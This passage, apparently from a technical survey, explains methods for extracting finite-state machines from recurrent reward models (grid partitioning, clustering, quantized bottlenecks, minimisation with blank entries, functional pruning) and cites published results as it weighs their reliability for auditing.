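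The conflict in region 3 was harmless because both destinations have the same future, but a majority vote can do serious damage. Suppose that, in the Timer task, the fifty waiting states all fall into one region. In each trajectory, this region leads back to itself 49 times and to the "switched" region once. The vote keeps only the transition back to the same region, so the machine never switches and always gives −1 for treasure. The vote discards only 2% of the transitions out of that region, but the machine gets every treasure reward after the switch wrong, so the share of discarded transitions is a poor guide to the damage.

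Before voting, an analyst can find the cause of a conflict by feeding the same raw observation to two hidden states from the region. If they move to regions with different futures, the region is too coarse. Otherwise the symbol may be too coarse, which the earlier test of moving observations within the range a symbol covers can show. Regrouping the hidden states cannot fix a symbol that is too coarse. Language recognisers can only have regions that are too coarse, because each of their symbols is a single fixed input.

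### Dividing the memory into a grid

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with small language recognisers whose memory neurons each output a number between 0 and 1. They divided each neuron's range into $q$ equal intervals, so $N$ neurons give $q^N$ cells. Their algorithm then explores the cells breadth-first:

- The cell containing the network's initial hidden state becomes the first machine state.
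- The algorithm feeds each symbol to that hidden state and sees which cells the results fall in. A cell reached for the first time becomes a new state, and a cell reached before only gets another arrow.
- The first hidden state to reach a cell represents the whole cell from then on.
- The search ends when every state has an arrow for every symbol.

In the worked example, two neurons with three intervals each give nine cells, some of which the search never reaches. After minimisation, the machine accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

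This search never detects transition conflicts because it follows only one hidden state per cell. Another hidden state in the same cell might have led to a different cell on the same input, so the extracted machine can depend on which hidden state the search reached first.

Breadth-first search has a further drawback for a reward model because it tries every symbol after every other. In the Key task, it would try `t` straight after `k`, which never happens in the environment. The network was not trained on such sequences, so its response to them may be arbitrary. Following recorded sequences avoids this problem.

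The number of intervals, $q$, must also be chosen. Omlin and Giles extracted machines with $q$ from 2 to 10 and took the smallest $q$ whose machine classified every training string correctly. They tested this rule on a random language that needs ten states, using networks with eight neurons. Networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000. The machines chosen by the rule misclassified 0.02%, and the other machines that fitted the training strings misclassified 4.41%.

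That is a good result for recovering the language, but not for auditing the network. If the machine is almost always right and the network is wrong on 4.59% of the strings, the two must disagree on about 4.57% of them. Because the rule selects for agreement with the training labels, the extracted machine leaves out the network's mistakes. An auditor of a reward model should choose $q$ by comparing the machine's rewards with the network's on sequences not used in the extraction.

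The number of grid cells also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With two intervals per neuron, 8 neurons give 256 cells and 50 give $2^{50}$, about 1.1 quadrillion. The search visits only reachable cells, but small variations in irrelevant neurons can still scatter equivalent hidden states over thousands of cells. In the comparison in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, neither a grid nor k-means clustering could handle networks of this size.

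Some reward models are small enough for a grid. The skip-connection models that Early and colleagues trained on navigation tasks have two memory numbers in the output vector and two in the cell vector. Dividing each number's range into three intervals gives 81 grid cells, and ten intervals give only 10,000. But cell vectors have no fixed range, so the analyst has to set the grid's limits from the recorded values.

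### Clustering the hidden states

Clustering algorithms place the regions where the data are. Three are common:

- **K-means** takes the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It assigns each hidden state to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its hidden states, and repeats.
- **DBSCAN** takes a radius instead. It looks for hidden states with enough neighbours within that radius and joins dense patches that touch, so its clusters can have any shape.
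- **Mean shift** moves candidate centres uphill towards the densest nearby area. A bandwidth sets how far "nearby" reaches, and the number of clusters follows from it.

All three depend on distance, so the scale of the numbers affects the grouping. If an LSTM's cell vector ranges from −20 to 20 and its output vector from −1 to 1, the grouping depends almost entirely on the cell vector. Rescaling each number to have the same spread prevents this, but it also magnifies numbers that hardly vary.

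Setting $k$ to the number of states the task needs often fails. Suppose a Key model's memory consists of two numbers. The first follows the agent's horizontal position and is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The second is 0.3 with the key and −0.3 without it, and half the hidden states have the key. K-means minimises the average squared distance from each hidden state to its centre. With $k=2$, splitting left from right gives an average of $1/12+0.09\approx0.17$, while splitting key from no key gives $1/3\approx0.33$. K-means therefore splits left from right, and each cluster mixes hidden states with and without the key. On `t`, both clusters would show rewards of 0 and 1.

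With $k=4$, the best solution has one cluster for each combination of side and key, with an average of 0.08. Minimisation then merges the four states into two. Minimisation can merge surplus regions but can't separate mixed ones, so it is safer to use too many clusters than too few.

### How often clusters match the true states

Muškardin and colleagues tested the clustering hypothesis on recurrent networks trained on 59 languages with known minimal machines. Five of the machines came from earlier work, including a model of a messaging server, and the rest were 30 random DFAs and 24 random Moore machines. For each language, they trained two kinds of simple recurrent network, as well as LSTMs and GRUs (a gated design with one memory vector instead of the LSTM's two). They trained two copies of each architecture at each of three sizes, for a total of 1,416 networks, and kept the 1,350 that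 were at least 80% accurate.

They then ran each network and the true machine side by side on 2,000 words of up to 15 symbols. This gave about 10,000 hidden states per network, each labelled with the state that the true machine had reached. If the clustering hypothesis holds, every cluster should contain hidden states with only one label.

Their ambiguity score measures how far a cluster falls short of this. For a cluster $c$ with $n_c$ hidden states, of which $n_{q,c}$ belong to true state $q$, the score is

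$$\mathrm{amb}(c)=-\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{n_{q,c}}{n_c}\,\log_{|Q|}\frac{n_{q,c}}{n_c},$$

where $Q$ is the set of true states and a state that doesn't occur in the cluster adds nothing. This is the entropy of the labels, scaled to run from 0 for a pure cluster to 1 for an even mixture of all the states. Take a cluster with 90 hidden states from one true state and 10 from another. If the true machine has two states, the score is

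$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx0.14+0.33=0.47.$$

With ten true states, the same cluster scores only 0.14, because the logarithm's base is 10. This makes scores hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of states. The score for a whole clustering is the average over its clusters, weighted by cluster size. Muškardin and colleagues call a clustering perfect when that average is 0.

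| Method | Perfect clusterings, out of 1,350 | Average weighted ambiguity | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, given the true states | 1,235 (91%) | 0.004 | 8 |
| K-means, $k$ = true number of states | 49 (4%) | 0.395 | 8.5 |
| K-means, $k$ = 4 times that number | 432 (32%) | 0.068 | 33 |
| K-means, $k$ = 8 times that number | 783 (58%) | 0.018 | 67 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 639 (47%) | 0.050 | 99 |
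| Mean shift, a quarter of the default bandwidth | 1,296 (96%) | 0.011 | 136 |
| Mean shift, an eighth of the default bandwidth | 1,331 (99%) | 0.005 | 391 |

Logistic regression, unlike clustering, uses the state labels to fit flat boundaries between the states, so its 91% result means that such boundaries nearly always exist. Finding them without labels is harder. K-means with as many clusters as states succeeded for only 4% of networks, and with eight times as many clusters for 58%. The worst weighted ambiguity at the larger setting was 0.67, which in an eight-state task is the score of a cluster split evenly among four states.

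Mean shift has the best scores, partly because a cluster with one member is always pure. The algorithm is slow, so Muškardin and colleagues gave it only a quarter of the hidden states, about 2,500 per network. At the smallest bandwidth it split these into up to about 1,500 clusters, which hardly groups them at all. A quarter of the default bandwidth gives a fairer picture, with 136 clusters on average and 96% perfect.

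When a clustering was perfect, the researchers built a machine with one state per cluster, which minimised to the true machine. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 in the runs they plotted. Clusters were cleanest in GRUs and least clean in simple networks with ReLU units, whose activations have no upper limit. An LSTM's cell vector has no fixed limit either, which is another reason to rescale it.

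The ambiguity score can be computed only when the true machine is known, which for reward models means using a simulated judge. Even then, it compares the network's memory with the task, so if the network learned a different rule, the score may be high even when the clusters describe the network well. An auditor can instead take pairs of hidden states from the same cluster, run the network from each on the same observations, and check whether the rewards stay in the same bins.

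### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) argues that these methods can produce finite-state descriptions of systems that are not finite-state. Two hidden states belong to the same machine state only if all their future outputs match. A partition instead groups hidden states by their current positions, which in some systems are weak predictors of their later positions.

One of Kolen's examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step, keeps only the fractional part, and outputs A, B or C depending on which third the number is in. Starting values of 0.400 and 0.401 both output B, and their outputs agree for the next eight steps. On the ninth, the first number is 0.8 and gives C, while the second is 0.312 and gives A. Halving the initial gap only delays the split by a step. However finely one divides the interval, numbers that start in the same region eventually land in different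 ones, so the extracted machine looks random even though the system is deterministic. Kolen also built a recurrent network with this behaviour. A thousand hidden states started within a ball of radius 0.01, and after fifty steps they had spread over all the states the network could reach.

The other half of the argument is that the observer's choice of regions can create the structure. For example, a camera might record at fixed intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of nearly the same length. Across wheels of many speeds, these sequences form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because the runs can be arbitrarily long and each run of "left" has to nearly match the length of the run of "right" before it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two,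 the language moves into a still more complex class, even though the wheels haven't changed.

Kolen accepts extraction as a way to design an automaton, after which the network is discarded. An auditor can't discard the network, because it will be used to train the agent.

The 2023 experiments by Muškardin and colleagues address part of this. They took their labels from an independent machine, so the match between clusters and true states can't be a product of the partition. They also found that ambiguity stayed constant on sequences of 100 to 200 symbols in networks that remained accurate at that length, which is evidence against the slow spreading that Kolen described. But their networks learned languages that were finite-state by construction. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learn languages no DFA can process. Clustering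 the hidden states of such a network would still yield a finite machine. A reward model trained on human judgements could have learned either kind of language. The best settings in the 2023 study are also hard to copy, because $k$ was a multiple of the number of true states, which an auditor doesn't know.

Perturbing a hidden state gives more direct evidence. The analyst changes the state slightly, runs the network from both the original and the changed state on the same observations, and tracks the gap between the resulting hidden states. If the gap shrinks, the network is settling back into a stable state. If it persists without growing, the network probably stores a continuous quantity, such as the charge in the Charger task, and any division into regions is arbitrary. If it grows until the rewards differ, the network behaves like Kolen's example near that state.

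The thesis mentioned above conjectures that finite automata approximate a network well when its weights stretch the distances between hidden states only a little. If one update multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most $L$, then after $t$ steps on the same inputs the distance is at most $L^t$ times its original value. But $L$ can't be below 1 everywhere. With $L=0.9$, the difference between having the key and not having it would fall to at most about 0.5% of its size in fifty steps, and the network would lose that information. A good Key model shrinks distances within each region and keeps the regions apart.

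Another response is to stop grouping hidden states by distance. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extract Moore machines by discretising a network's behaviour, regardless of its layout or weights. This is closer to the definition of state that Kolen insisted on.

### Splitting regions that conflict

An algorithm can use conflicts to improve the partition instead of settling them by vote. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) does this for transducers, finite-state machines that read one string and write another. Its networks learn to inflect words, turn spelling into pronunciation and modernise old spellings. At each step the network predicts the output from both its hidden state and the next input symbol, so it corresponds to a Mealy machine, as the skip-connection reward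 models do.

After clustering the hidden states with k-means, the algorithm checks each region, beginning with the initial one. If the same symbol leads from a region to several destinations or outputs, each more often than a set threshold, the algorithm trains a classifier to separate the region's hidden states by what happened next, then splits the region along the classifier's boundary. Because a split can create new conflicts in the regions that lead into the divided one, the algorithm checks those again. Finally, it drops conflicting transitions below the threshold and minimises the machine.

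On the Timer example, this would correct the error caused by the majority vote. The fifty waiting states start in one region, and the classifier first separates the last one because it leads to "switched". The remaining region now leads to itself 48 times per trajectory and to the new region once, so it splits again. The splitting continues backwards until each waiting state has its own region, provided the network's hidden states for different step counts are far enough apart to separate.

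Splitting would do harm in the Key example with left and right regions. Region 3 leads to both region 3 and region 4 on `n`, so the algorithm would try to separate agents about to drift right from the others. Their hidden states don't contain that information, because it depends on the next move. An analyst should therefore merge destinations with the same future before looking for conflicts that justify a split.

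On word inflection, the extracted machines were sometimes as accurate as handmade ones. For Cebuano, both got 86.5% of the test words right, but the extracted machine had 280 states and the handmade one 30. Accuracy was lower on pronunciation, between 6% and 60% depending on the language, partly because the sound of a letter can depend on what follows it, as with the "c" in "cat" and "cent". Rewards from a model that reads a trajectory forwards don't have this problem. In a further test on inflection and pronunciation datasets, Ginn and colleagues found that leaving out artificially generated strings and clustering only hidden states from the training data lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. This supports recording hidden states from more than the training trajectories.

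The evidence only partly transfers to reward models. The scores compare the machines with correct answers, not with the networks' own outputs, so they don't measure fidelity. The researchers also trained their networks to be easy to extract from, by penalising weight matrices that stretch distances, and they avoided LSTMs because the memory cell keeps information about earlier states. Recording the cell vector as part of the hidden state solves the memory cell problem in principle, but the earlier studies they cite still found LSTMs and GRUs harder to extract from. A team that trains its own reward model could add the same penalty, but it can't help with a model that is already trained.

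One can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a separate state for every recorded history and then merging states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used this method to recover faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small languages over 0 and 1.

### Why separate states merge during training

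Clustering would fail if every input history had its own separate hidden state, which is roughly what happens early in training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on streaming parity, where the network reads 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The minimal machine for this task has two states. One network, trained on all sequences of up to ten symbols, gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000.

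To see how the network got there, they extracted a machine after every pass through the training data. They gave each input sequence its own state, then treated states as the same if their hidden states were within a small distance of each other. At first there were few states and the outputs were random. Then the machine grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training sequence, so the network had in effect memorised the data. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the machine became finite, the error dropped at all sequence lengths at the same time.

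Their explanation relies on the network's outputs changing smoothly with its hidden state. Suppose two histories should give the same outputs from now on, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other's hidden state closer to the first one's also moves its outputs towards the right answer, so training tends to pull the two together. In a simplified mathematical model, two histories merge if they have the same correct output after every shared continuation and

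$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of shared continuations in the training data, $m$ is the length of the shorter history, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the architecture. $G$ is the factor by which one update shrinks distances at the start of training; it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. If $G=0.5$ and $n=0$, $G^{n-m}$ is 8 when $m=3$ and 1,024 when $m=10$. Long histories therefore merge first, and merging needs enough data and small enough initial weights. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output.

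Short histories may never merge, so the finished network had far more than two states, which standard minimisation reduced to two. Trained networks tend to contain redundant copies of the same state, which helps explain why k-means needed several times the true number of clusters in the 2023 experiments.

The theory assumes that each training sequence has its own correct output. Reward models often learn from returns, so their step rewards have no direct targets. Nobody has shown that their hidden states merge in the same way. For an Embedding Space LSTM, which outputs a running total, the condition predicts that the hidden states of histories with different totals won't merge, because their correct outputs always differ. Van Rossem and Saxe also warn that automata may describe networks incompletely when the data are continuous, as they usually are for reward models.

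Their extraction method suggests a quick check before clustering. The analyst counts the distinct hidden states in recordings of 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, treating nearby states as the same. For a network that has memorised its data, the count keeps rising with length. For a Timer model that only tracks elapsed steps, the count should level off at around 51. If a Key model's count is still climbing at 100 steps, the perturbation test can show whether the network is storing a continuous quantity, such as the agent's position, or has never settled into discrete states.

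## Inserting a quantized bottleneck into the network

Koul and colleagues insert a quantized bottleneck into a copy of the network, restricting its memory to discrete values, whereas grid and clustering methods group the hidden states of an unchanged network. The altered copy is itself a finite-state machine, so an analyst can tabulate its states and can also keep training it.

Their networks were GRUs that either chose actions or recognised languages. For a reward model, the analyst has to change the training target and handle the memory path more carefully, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

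### Training the bottleneck

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a middle layer. In this quantized bottleneck, each unit of the middle layer can hold only −1, 0 or 1. The analyst runs the trained network, records its hidden state $h$ at every step, and trains the autoencoder to bring its output $b(h)$ as close to $h$ as possible:

$$b(h)=D(\mathrm{quantize}(E(h))).$$

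The encoder $E$ turns the hidden state into a list of numbers between −1 and 1. The quantize step rounds each number to the nearest of the three values, and the decoder $D$ turns the rounded list, called a code, back into a hidden state. Each code is a candidate machine state. A bottleneck with $B$ units has $3^B$ possible codes, but *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that a network may not reach all of them. The bottlenecks that Koul and colleagues used for Atari games had at least 64 units, enough for about $3\times10^{30}$ codes, but no network used more than 3,000.

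Rounding makes the encoder hard to train because a tiny change in its output usually leaves the rounded value the same, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the encoder. Koul and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which calculates adjustments as if rounding left its input unchanged. The adjustments are only approximate, but they worked well in these experiments.

The encoder also needs a suitable function to squeeze its outputs into the range from −1 to 1. The usual choice, tanh, is steepest at 0, so a unit passes quickly through the values that round to 0 and seldom settles there. Koul and colleagues use this function instead:

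$$\phi(x)=1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x).$$

The two terms of $\phi$ have slopes of 1.5 and −1.5 at 0, so they cancel and the curve is flat there. An input of 0.2 gives 0.20 under tanh but 0.03 under $\phi$. Inputs from about −0.8 to 0.8 round to 0 under $\phi$, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 under tanh.

Codes with a low reconstruction error can still lose information that matters for the reward. In the k-means example, two clusters kept the agent's position and lost the key. A bottleneck with one unit would do the same, because dividing the position into thirds with its three codes leaves an average squared error of about 0.13, compared with 0.33 for recording the key. Adding units or fine-tuning on rewards helps.

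### Inserting it and fine-tuning

The analyst inserts the trained bottleneck between the recurrent layer's output at one step and its input at the next. A similar bottleneck between the feature extractor and the recurrent layer turns observations into discrete symbols. If both reproduced their inputs perfectly, the network would behave as before.

The method works only if no continuous memory bypasses the bottleneck. In one task from *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns early on which side to grasp an object and where to put it, then waits before doing either, so it has to remember two yes-or-no facts, or two bits. When the researchers quantized only a readout of a GRU's memory and left the GRU's state continuous, the codes carried 1.06 bits. The continuous state held the rest, so a machine made from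 those codes would have been missing part of the policy's memory.

For a reward model with an LSTM, the output vector and the cell vector have to go through the bottleneck together. If a skip connection carries features to the reward head, the observation bottleneck also has to come before the features branch off. Otherwise the head still receives continuous numbers, and the reward can vary within a symbol. This design hasn't had the same testing as the GRU version. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to a second kind of agent after replacing its LSTM with a GRU.

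Reconstruction is never perfect, so the altered copy may behave differently from the original. Koul and colleagues then fine-tune the copy on runs recorded from the original network, training it to match the original's probabilities for all the actions. This was much more stable than training it to pick the same action.

A reward model has no action probabilities, so its copy should match the original's step rewards. If $r_t$ is the original's reward at step $t$ and $\tilde r_t$ is the copy's, fine-tuning can minimise

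$$L=\frac{\sum_t w_t(\tilde r_t-r_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where the weight $w_t$ controls how much each step counts. Suppose one step in fifty pays 1 and the rest pay 0. With equal weights, a copy that always outputs 0 has an error of only 0.02. If the weights give paying and non-paying steps the same total influence, its error is 0.5.

Matching returns would be too weak a target, since a return doesn't show when each reward was given. Matching the human labels would remove the original model's mistakes from the copy, as choosing a grid by its agreement with the training labels did.

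### Reading off the machine

Koul and colleagues run the altered network and record the old code, the symbol, the new code and the action at each step. These records give a table with a row for each distinct code, a column for each distinct symbol, and the next code in each entry. The table lists rewards by row for an Instance Space LSTM and by entry for a skip-connection model.

Transition conflicts, which cause trouble after clustering, can't occur here. The decoder always maps a given code to the same hidden state and a given symbol to the same features, so each pair of code and symbol leads to one next code. This is no longer guaranteed if the analyst keeps hand-written symbols and feeds the network raw observations.

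The last step is minimisation, in which Koul and colleagues merge states, as well as symbols that have the same effect in every state. For a reward model, the analyst has to bin the rewards before this step.

### What the experiments found

The first tests used Mode Counter environments, where the correct machine is known. The environment moves through four hidden modes, and the agent must pick the action for the current one. In Amnesia, each observation reveals the mode. In Blind, observations reveal nothing, so the agent has to count steps through a fixed sequence. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when that mode begins, so the agent has to remember it and count.

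Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes on each and recovered the exact minimal machine in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was Tracker with four units in each bottleneck, where the copy was 98% accurate and its minimised machine had 50 states instead of 10. Either bottleneck alone gave a perfect score, so the failure came from their combined errors. The method recovered all ten states of Blind, which is the closest of the three to the Timer reward because both depend on counting steps.

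Results on the Tomita languages were similar. Their inputs are already symbols, so these networks needed only the memory bottleneck. Eleven of fourteen machines were exact. Grammar 5 accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. With 16 units, the copy used 316 codes, which minimisation reduced to the correct four. With 8 units, it used 192, and minimisation left 115.

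The smaller bottleneck's eight units allow 6,561 codes, which is plenty. The copy that used it was 96% accurate, and minimisation can't merge states that a mistake has made different, so a few errors can add dozens of states to the minimised machine. The other failures were on grammar 6, where the original network was only 99% accurate. A surprisingly large minimised machine is a reason to compare the copy with the original before concluding that the reward is complicated.

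For the Atari games, nobody knew the right machine in advance. These are the results with 64 memory units and 100 observation units:

| Game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 | 4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 | 33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
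| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |

With the other three combinations of sizes, the Pong machine has only three states, one for each action. The Freeway machine has a single state and always moves up. The Bowling machine has only one symbol, so it plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever is on the screen.

In Breakout, the network lost almost its whole score when the bottleneck was inserted, and fine-tuning recovered only part of it. Doubling the memory units didn't help, and the fine-tuned scores were then 377 and 379. The researchers traced the loss to rare moments that the bottleneck reproduced poorly. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The network with the bottleneck didn't press it, and the game timed out. Reconstruction error is averaged over all recorded steps, so a moment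 that comes up once a game hardly affects it. The researchers had already varied the training data by switching to partly random actions at random points, but that wasn't enough.

The same thing could easily happen with a reward model, because the steps that matter most are often rare. A model might deduct 10 points for a collision that occurs once in ten thousand steps. A bottleneck could miss the collision and still have a low average error. An analyst should include many copies of such steps in the training data and check the error on each kind of event separately.

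The eight-state Breakout machine scored 423, the same as the fine-tuned copy. It describes the copy faithfully but the original network poorly, so any measure of fidelity has to compare the machine with the original.

### Blank entries in the table

Most of the table is empty. One of the Pong machines had 373 codes and 372 symbols, so its table had 138,756 entries. A 10,000-step recording would fill only 7% of them, even if every step landed on a new entry.

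Minimising a full table is easy, but blanks make it harder. In *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines*, Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022) study machines with missing entries, which they use to design circuits. A blank means any behaviour is acceptable, so the algorithm can fill it with whatever lets it merge the most states. The smaller machine is compatible with the larger one but not equivalent to it. Finding the smallest compatible machine is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large table.

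A circuit designer can use this freedom, but an auditor can't, because the network does something definite in every one of those cases, even though the recording doesn't include it.

Suppose every recorded agent in the Key task happened to collect the key before reaching the treasure. The table for a network that has learned the task has one blank:

| State | on `k` | on `t` | on `n` |
|---|---|---|---|
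| A: no key yet | B, pay 0 | never recorded | A, pay 0 |
| B: key held | B, pay 0 | B, pay 1 | B, pay 0 |

No recorded entry in A conflicts with one in B, so minimisation merges them into a single state that outputs a reward of 1 for every `t`. The auditor would conclude that the network rewards treasure without the key. If the analyst fills the missing entry with 0 instead, minimisation gives the correct two-state machine, even if the network does reward treasure without the key. Neither machine shows what the network does in this case, but running the network on one sequence that reaches the treasure without the key would.

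Blanks can also make the minimized machine arbitrary. Early and colleagues' navigation trajectories last 100 steps, so a code that appears only at the last step has no outgoing entries. It is compatible with both A and B, even if they are incompatible with each other. The algorithm can merge it with either one, and the machine is the same size either way.

Some blanks are harmless because they stand for sequences that the environment makes impossible, such as `k` followed immediately by `t`. This fits the theory that Li and colleagues develop for imitation policies, which treats two histories as interchangeable if they call for the same actions under every continuation that is possible after both. But Li and colleagues define "possible" by the behaviour of one fixed expert. An agent that trains on a reward model will look for new behaviour, so a sequence that no agent has tried yet may become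 common later.

The safest remedy is to fill the table by running the network. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) do this for policies in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*. They decode each code into a hidden state, feed in every observation, record the next code and the action, and then drop the codes that the machine can't reach. For the Breakout machine in the table above, this would take about 3.6 million single-step runs, which is little compute. But as with breadth-first search on a grid, many of these pairs never occur, and the network's arbitrary responses to them can prevent states from merging when they should. An analyst should therefore mark each entry as recorded, computed or impossible, and be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on the computed ones.

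### Merged situations and unnecessary branches

Danesh and colleagues, a group that includes two of the original authors, re-examined these machines and found the minimal ones hard to understand because minimisation had merged situations that look quite different to a person. One state of the Ms. Pac-Man machine included a frame with a ghost right next to Pac-Man, another with no ghost threatening, and others from the start and end of the game.

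They also counted decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. Before minimisation, one Boxing machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it ran through a fixed sequence. After minimisation it had 19 states, all of them decision points. Merging states from different moments had combined their outgoing transitions, which made the merged states look like decision points.

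Both machines scored 100. The game was deterministic, so each run followed the same path and never reached an entry that minimisation had filled in. This casts some doubt on Koul and colleagues' original conclusion that their Pong policy used no memory. They based it on each symbol leading to the same state from every state, but the table had so many blanks that minimisation could easily have produced this pattern by filling them in.

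Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the large machine and simplify only the drawing of it:

- A chain of states without any branching becomes one arrow, labelled with its length.
- Loops that the run goes round only once become part of the chain.
- Several arrows between the same two states become one arrow, labelled with the number of symbols.
- The stretches at the start and end of a game, when actions have no effect, become a single arrow each.

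None of this changes what the machine does. A Bowling machine with 630 states had five decision points. To find out what a decision depends on, the researchers compare two observations that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference.

The Timer example suggests that this could suit a reward model well, with some changes. The fifty waiting states form a chain, so they would fold into one arrow of length 50 leading to the "switched" state, but the arrow must keep its rewards, here −1 for `t` and 0 for `n`. In a reward machine, two arrows should merge only if they give the same reward, and a chain should fold only where the reward rule stays constant. Loops need more caution, because an agent that went round a loop once in the recording might go round it a thousand times if the loop gives a reward.

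The simplified drawings still showed branches that made no obvious sense. In Pong, one machine had a single decision point, where it entered one of three loops once per round. The branch depended on the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds.

Danesh and colleagues use functional pruning to test whether such branches matter. At each decision point, they remove branches one at a time, from least to most used, sending the machine down the most common branch instead. They measure the score again after each removal and leave the branch out if the score holds up.

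| Task | Decision points: before, pruned, minimised | Score: before, pruned, minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0, 0, 19 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Space Invaders | 102, 0, 30 | 1,820, 1,820, 1,820 |
| Lunar Lander, smaller bottleneck | 195, 184, 41 | 180.4, 172.2, 165 |
| Lunar Lander, larger bottleneck | 249, 230, 19 | 204.9, 197.3, 147 |

On all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. The policies could have played a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen. The same was true of agents trained with a different algorithm. Someone who looked only at which pixels influenced the actions would have concluded that the agents were tracking the ball.

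In Lunar Lander, by contrast, almost all the decision points survived, since the starting conditions vary and no fixed sequence of thruster firings lands every time. The minimised machines also lost far more of the score than the pruned ones, 58 points in the worse case. Made-up entries are the most likely reason, because a varied environment keeps producing state-symbol pairs that are not in the recording.

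A reward model has no score of its own, so to prune one, you would remove a branch and measure how much the rewards change. The average change is a bad test because a branch that matters in one trajectory out of a thousand barely affects it, and that branch might be a quirk that an agent would learn to exploit. I would keep any branch that noticeably changes the reward on even one realistic probe.

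The Atari result also suggests that if an analyst records a reward model on one agent in a deterministic game, elapsed time alone will predict every reward, so a machine that ignores the observations will fit perfectly. More varied recordings can produce machines that are too large to analyse easily, as Danesh and colleagues found with randomised Atari games, where different episodes produced mostly separate sets of states.

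### Quantizing afterwards or from the start

Training the network with discrete memory from the start removes the need to compare a quantized copy with the original. This only helps a team that is still choosing its reward model, because an auditor has to work with the model that exists. Such networks are also harder to train. Koul and colleagues couldn't train a good Atari policy this way, although ordinary recurrent policies learned the same games.

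Galesloot and colleagues compared three options on planning tasks in which an agent has limited information. They trained a bottleneck on the finished network's hidden states, trained one along with the network, or clustered the hidden states with k-means. The numbers are median costs over 20 runs, so lower is better:

| Task | Bottleneck added afterwards | Bottleneck trained with the network | K-means |
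|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 102.95 | failed | 103.30 |
| Avoid | 20.19 | 19.90 | 18.51 |
| Evade | 37.96 | failed | 37.61 |
| Intercept | 79.71 | 66.00 | 56.20 |

Training the bottleneck with the network worked better on two tasks and failed on the other two. K-means did best on three of the four, so adding a bottleneck isn't always worthwhile. These results measure how well the extracted controllers performed, and a controller can perform well without copying its network closely. The researchers also found that reconstruction error rose as the policy improved, so a well-trained network may be harder to quantize than a partly trained one.

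A compromise is to leave the original network unchanged and train a separate discrete network to imitate it. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* because three-valued bottlenecks have three weaknesses. The number of codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory can't update at random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. Their imitator chooses among a fixed number of memory states, which the analyst sets. During training, the choice is a smooth blend of states that gradually sharpens towards a single state. Afterwards they run the network from every state on every observation, so the transition table has no blanks.

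On seven planning problems, imitators with three states performed nearly as well as the original networks. In a drone task, the success rate was 0.58, compared with 0.61 for the original. The gap was wider on some harder problems, where one controller had to handle many versions of an environment. When Hudák and colleagues trained the same imitator with a continuous memory, it performed about as well as the original, so the gap came from the discrete memory, not the training method.

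That check would work just as well for a reward model, with step rewards in place of actions. If an imitator with a continuous memory reproduces the rewards and one with a discrete memory doesn't, the reward probably needs more states than the analyst allowed. If both fail, the problem is in the symbols or the training. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) also uses bottleneck insertion, to extract controllers that software can formally verify.

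Li and colleagues built discrete memory into policies from the start and trained them to imitate an expert. Training became less reliable as the delay between seeing a fact and using it grew. Adding a temporary training signal that made each code predict the expert's later actions helped, and 36 of 40 runs then learned to remember what they needed. When the codes had to match the internal state of a teacher network that could look back over the whole history, only 3 of 40 did. The teacher could look a fact up again when it needed it, so its state didn't have to hold the fact in the meantime. A recurrent reward model's hidden state does have to hold the fact, so it is a better target for a bottleneck than that result suggests.

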